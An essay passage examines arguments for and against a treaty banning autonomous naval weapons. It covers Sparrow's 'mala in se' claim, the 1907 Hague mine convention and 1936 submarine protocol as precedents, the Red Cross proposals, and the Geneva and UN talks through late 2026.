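Lawyers distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves (*mala in se*), such as murder, from acts that are wrong only because a law forbids them, such as driving on the left in France. Sparrow wants a treaty to recognise autonomous weapons as *mala in se*. But on his account, killing by robot is disrespectful partly because people regard it that way. He admits that putting weapons in this category by treaty is "more-than-a-little intellectually unsettling", since anything in it is supposed to be evil whatever the law says.

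He answers that people have always argued about which weapons belong in the category. They once considered some weapons now in it legitimate, and came to treat chemical and nuclear weapons as prohibited only after a period of moral argument. He writes that if the campaign against autonomous weapons succeeds, we will understand it to have recognised truths that existed before the ban.

That is a prediction about what people will believe and doesn't show that they will be right. If the campaign fails and the public gets used to the weapons, people will presumably believe there was nothing to recognise. Neither outcome could change whether the weapons were evil beforehand.

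Sparrow's examples don't help his argument much either. Gas damaged soldiers' lungs regardless of what anyone thought of it, and campaigners opposed cluster munitions, another of his parallels, largely because unexploded bomblets went on killing civilians. Nuclear weapons are a doubtful example of an accepted prohibition, because the states that have them have not given them up, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to say that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance.

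A false surrender is a closer parallel. A white flag means surrender only by convention, yet a crew that raises one to lure an enemy within range commits a real betrayal, and would do so even if no treaty forbade it. Sparrow could say the same about killing by robot, since the convention he has in mind is a shared social understanding, not a legal agreement. But a false white flag also endangers every crew that later tries to surrender, which is a good reason to forbid it even if nobody felt betrayed. Sparrow would need to show either that autonomous weapons cause a similar harm or that the understanding about them is as settled as the one about white flags, and the surveys do not show that it is.

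He could stop calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves and still support a ban. States often forbid things that are not evil in themselves. A 1907 rule, for example, required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour. The drafters set that limit because they needed a number, not because a mine becomes evil after an hour, and the limit made shipping safer. An autonomous weapons treaty could be justified in the same way.

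Some critics call a ban premature because nobody has yet seen whether these weapons do better or worse than others. Sparrow replies that this objection has little force, because the disrespect lies in using the weapons and not in their effects. He would lose this reply if a ban were only a useful rule, because the ban's effects would then be what matters and the critics would be right to ask for evidence. Sparrow claims only that there is an ethical case for working towards a treaty. He leaves open whether a treaty is realistic and whether it is worth the military advantage that states would give up.

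### What a ban might cost

Lucas, like Anderson and Waxman, thinks a ban would do little good and some harm. They object that its terms would be vague and hard to enforce, that it would rule out weapons that might harm fewer civilians, and that existing law already covers the dangers.

Autonomy is expected to develop in small steps, so it may be impossible to say which step makes a weapon autonomous. A ban may therefore have a vague boundary, but so do many useful laws. Opponents of a ban themselves rely on the rule against "excessive" civilian deaths, though nobody can say exactly how many deaths are excessive. States have also made some progress on defining autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks.

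Verification is harder because an inspector can count submarines but can't tell from the hull whether the software needs a human order to attack. After an attack, the evidence may be on the seabed. When the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* sank in 2010, killing 46 sailors, an international team recovered parts of a torpedo and concluded that a North Korean submarine had fired it. North Korea denied involvement. If investigators can't get agreement on which country sank a ship, they are unlikely to prove that the weapon attacked without a human decision.

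In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists and members of ICRAC, proposed a partial remedy. Armed forces would keep tamper-proof records of each attack, including the operator's commands, and show them to inspectors if another state complained. This could work for boats that people steer by video link. It would also work for a submerged vehicle, because the record would contain no operator's command, but only if the owner admitted that the vehicle had been there.

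Asaro replies that every arms-control treaty is difficult to implement and that this one need not be harder than the others. He says the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate either weapon but made both harder to produce at a profit and harder to use without repercussions. That was a fair argument in 2012, but stigma restrained some countries only while they felt safe. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

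The strength of Lucas's concern about losing weapons that might spare civilians depends on who would obey the ban. Suppose that in every thousand attacks, human crews wrongly sink ten ships, careful navies' well-tested machines wrongly sink two, and careless navies' poor machines wrongly sink twenty. Suppose also that each group of navies makes a thousand attacks, and that any navy that obeys the ban goes back to using crews.

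| | Careful navies | Careless navies | Total wrongly sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Only careful navies obey | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| All navies obey | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With these invented figures, a ban saves two ships if every navy obeys it, but leads to the loss of eight more if only the careful navies do. If the careful navies obey fully, the ban saves ships only if the careless ones return at least four-fifths of their attacks to human crews. The example assumes that careless navies' crews are as good as everyone else's, but it shows why Lucas regards enforcement as a moral problem as well as a practical one. It would not persuade Asaro, who thinks a navy must not delegate these decisions even if others do.

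The last objection is that the law needs no addition. Lucas would supplement it with his precepts, which navies could adopt without a treaty. Anderson and Waxman, as Asaro quotes them, also oppose leaving the weapons with "few or no constraints", and want the United States to influence international expectations before those expectations become fixed. Existing law forbids sinking a ferry, but it doesn't clearly state whether a person must judge each attack, and Asaro and Lucas read the same rules differently on this point. A treaty could settle that disagreement, possibly in Lucas's favour, by permitting a navy to make the judgement before launch.

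### Mines in 1907, submarines in 1936

Navies have twice accepted rules on weapons that raised similar problems. Contact mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking ships after the war ended, and China told the Hague conference of 1907 that they had killed 500 to 600 of its people. Britain wanted to ban drifting contact mines outright and confine minefields to coastal waters, but Germany and other naval powers would not agree.

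The convention that emerged required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour, moored mines if they broke loose, and torpedoes if they missed. It also forbade laying contact mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object" of stopping merchant ships. A navy could always claim another purpose, and France and Germany refused to accept even this rule. Minelayers had to warn shipping when military needs allowed, and remove their mines after the war.

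The convention did little to restrain the use of mines in the First World War. It applied only if every state in the war had joined, and Russia had not. Within a day of Britain's declaration of war, a German ship was laying mines off the Suffolk coast, which sank the cruiser HMS *Amphion* the next morning. In 1918 the United States and Britain laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway. By 1939 Germany had magnetic mines, which the convention's wording did not cover because they explode without touching a ship.

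Still, the convention had some effect. In 1986 the International Court of Justice relied on the convention's principles when it found that the United States had acted unlawfully by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning. The rule on torpedoes seems to have caused the least trouble. A torpedo that stays live after missing its target is as dangerous to the navy that fired it as to anyone else, so navies had their own reasons to obey.

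Britain first tried to abolish submarines, proposing a ban at the Washington conference of 1921–22 and again in London in 1930. France and other weaker naval powers refused, because submarines were a cheap defence against large fleets. The states settled for a rule on how submarines could be used, which they restated in the London Protocol of 1936. A submarine had to follow the same rules as a surface warship and could not sink a merchant ship before getting the people aboard to safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was suitable and land or another vessel was near enough.

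All the main naval powers, including Germany and Japan, accepted the protocol. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. German captains had orders to follow the protocol, and this one apparently mistook the liner for an armed ship. Germany soon loosened those orders. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made it dangerous for a submarine to surface and stop one. Little more than two years after the *Athenia* sank, the United States was also attacking merchant ships without warning.

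The Nuremberg judges did not find Dönitz guilty over his attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they held that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones had broken the protocol. Although the protocol had failed to prevent these sinkings, it helped to define them as a crime afterwards.

Asaro could argue from this that rules on use fail once navies own a weapon, so states should ban this class of weapon before they build it. Lucas could point out that states refused to ban submarines, for reasons that apply equally to autonomous vehicles. Both would be right about the history. The 1936 rule required submarines to surface and linger, which deprived them of the concealment that made them useful. Requiring an uncrewed submarine to signal for permission before each attack would have much the same effect, and a navy losing a war would be tempted to ignore the requirement. Requiring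 the vehicle to disarm itself after a fixed time is closer to the rule on torpedoes. This would disadvantage the owner less, and it would protect the owner's ships too.

This comparison supports a ban more strongly on the surface than underwater, because on the surface, asking permission to attack often reveals little that the enemy doesn't already know. Even if navies would break a rule, the comparison doesn't show that the rule is morally mistaken.

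### Forbidding less

The Red Cross has proposed a narrower ban since 2021. It would cover autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force to people. The proposal would allow the rest, with limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. Users would have to keep these weapons away from civilians, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and intervene in time.

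Under Sparrow's definition, a navy could escape a treaty by simplifying its software. The first ban avoids this problem because the Red Cross wants weapons to be predictable, so simpler software would be a reason to permit one. The vehicle that adjusted its own classifier on patrol and sank the ferry would probably be illegal, but one with a fixed list of forty warship signatures might not be.

It is unclear whether the second ban would cover crewed warships. The vehicle that sank the destroyer searched for a ship's sound, and the Red Cross would let autonomous weapons attack objects such as warships. So the proposal would forbid a machine from selecting one rifleman on a beach but might allow it to select a ship with three hundred sailors aboard. Asaro would object that the sailors have the same right to life as the rifleman. A defender of the proposal could say that a machine targeting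 individuals has to classify human beings, and that people can leave a tank or a ship to surrender. The second argument is weaker in mid-ocean, where sailors who leave their ship may well die.

The distinction is useful in some marginal cases, however. A rule based on it would forbid a weapon that attacked lifeboats or survivors in the water, and a harbour gun that fired automatically at divers. It is less clear whether the rule would cover an attack on a rubber boat carrying four commandos, because a sensor might detect a boat but the attack would be meant to stop the men.

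Even if the destroyer counts as an object, the attack on it might break the proposed limits. The vehicle had been out of contact for six days, so nobody could supervise it or intervene. A shorter patrol in a small area of deep water, with the vehicle regularly listening for a recall, would come closer to complying. Lucas could accept nearly all of these limits, since they resemble the conditions he would set for a navy testing the machine. Sparrow might accept them too if the public is repelled mainly by machines that hunt people. Asaro could accept them only as a first step.

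### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. When its Sixth Review Conference ended in December 2021, the ICRC (2021) called the outcome a missed opportunity. It was confident that states would find a path to a binding instrument the following year, but they didn't. In 2023, states instructed their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

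The group agreed on its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United States said the report contained the first agreed description of what sets these weapons apart. Colombia wanted future work to rely on the chair's interpretation of that description as well as the description itself, which suggests that states may read it differently. The report affirms that the law of war applies and that complying with it requires human control and judgement. It includes some prohibitions, ways of reducing risk, and measures on accountability.

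Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version drops references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It therefore contains little of what Asaro, Sparrow and the Red Cross most wanted. Asaro's duty applies to giving a machine the ability to decide to kill, which is largely a matter of design, and the Red Cross's first ban depends on predictability.

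The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting the following week, records Italy's delegate saying that people may exercise the required judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If states read the report that way, an officer who plans a patrol and then loses contact might still meet its requirement. France regretted the lack of agreement on limiting a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, which matters for any vehicle that keeps adapting after launch.

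The transcript also records what the main naval powers wanted next:

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Several years' work to clarify how existing law applies, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges |
| Russia | No convincing case for new restrictions; each state should choose its own forms of human control |
| China | Further development of rules, under a mandate acceptable to all |
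| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support that preserves the September consensus |
| France | Open to negotiating an instrument, but willing to accept less for the sake of consensus |
| India | More time for deliberation, without stigmatising new technology |
| Japan | Work towards rules by consensus, balancing humanitarian and security concerns |
| South Korea | Continued work in the expert group, with all major states taking part |

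Human Rights Watch reported that by then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists seven countries that formally proposed such negotiations for the Seventh Review Conference in November: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to their proposal. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The Red Cross again regretted a missed opportunity. The new instructions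 go further than those of 2023 because they call for an instrument and not just its elements, but states could comply by producing a non-binding document.

Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and delayed the proceedings from the first day. The United States was reluctant to accept a binding protocol but looked for a compromise, while China was among the states that supported one or were open to it. The article inconsistently lists European states as supporting or open to a protocol, and Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement.

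Support looks wider in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its disarmament committee approved resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025, with 8, 13 and 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025, and Russia voted against all three. In October 2026, according to the Red Cross, 163 states backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. These totals don't measure support for a ban, because the 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report and an "instrument" need not be binding.

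Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as states did with cluster munitions in 2008. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to build these weapons stayed out. This is a serious problem at sea, where only a few navies are likely to operate long-range, armed, uncrewed submarines. But a treaty without them could still make the weapons harder to use. Panama, one of the seven sponsors, flags one of the world's largest merchant fleets and could agree with other shipping states to close their ports to any navy's autonomous armed craft and their support ships.
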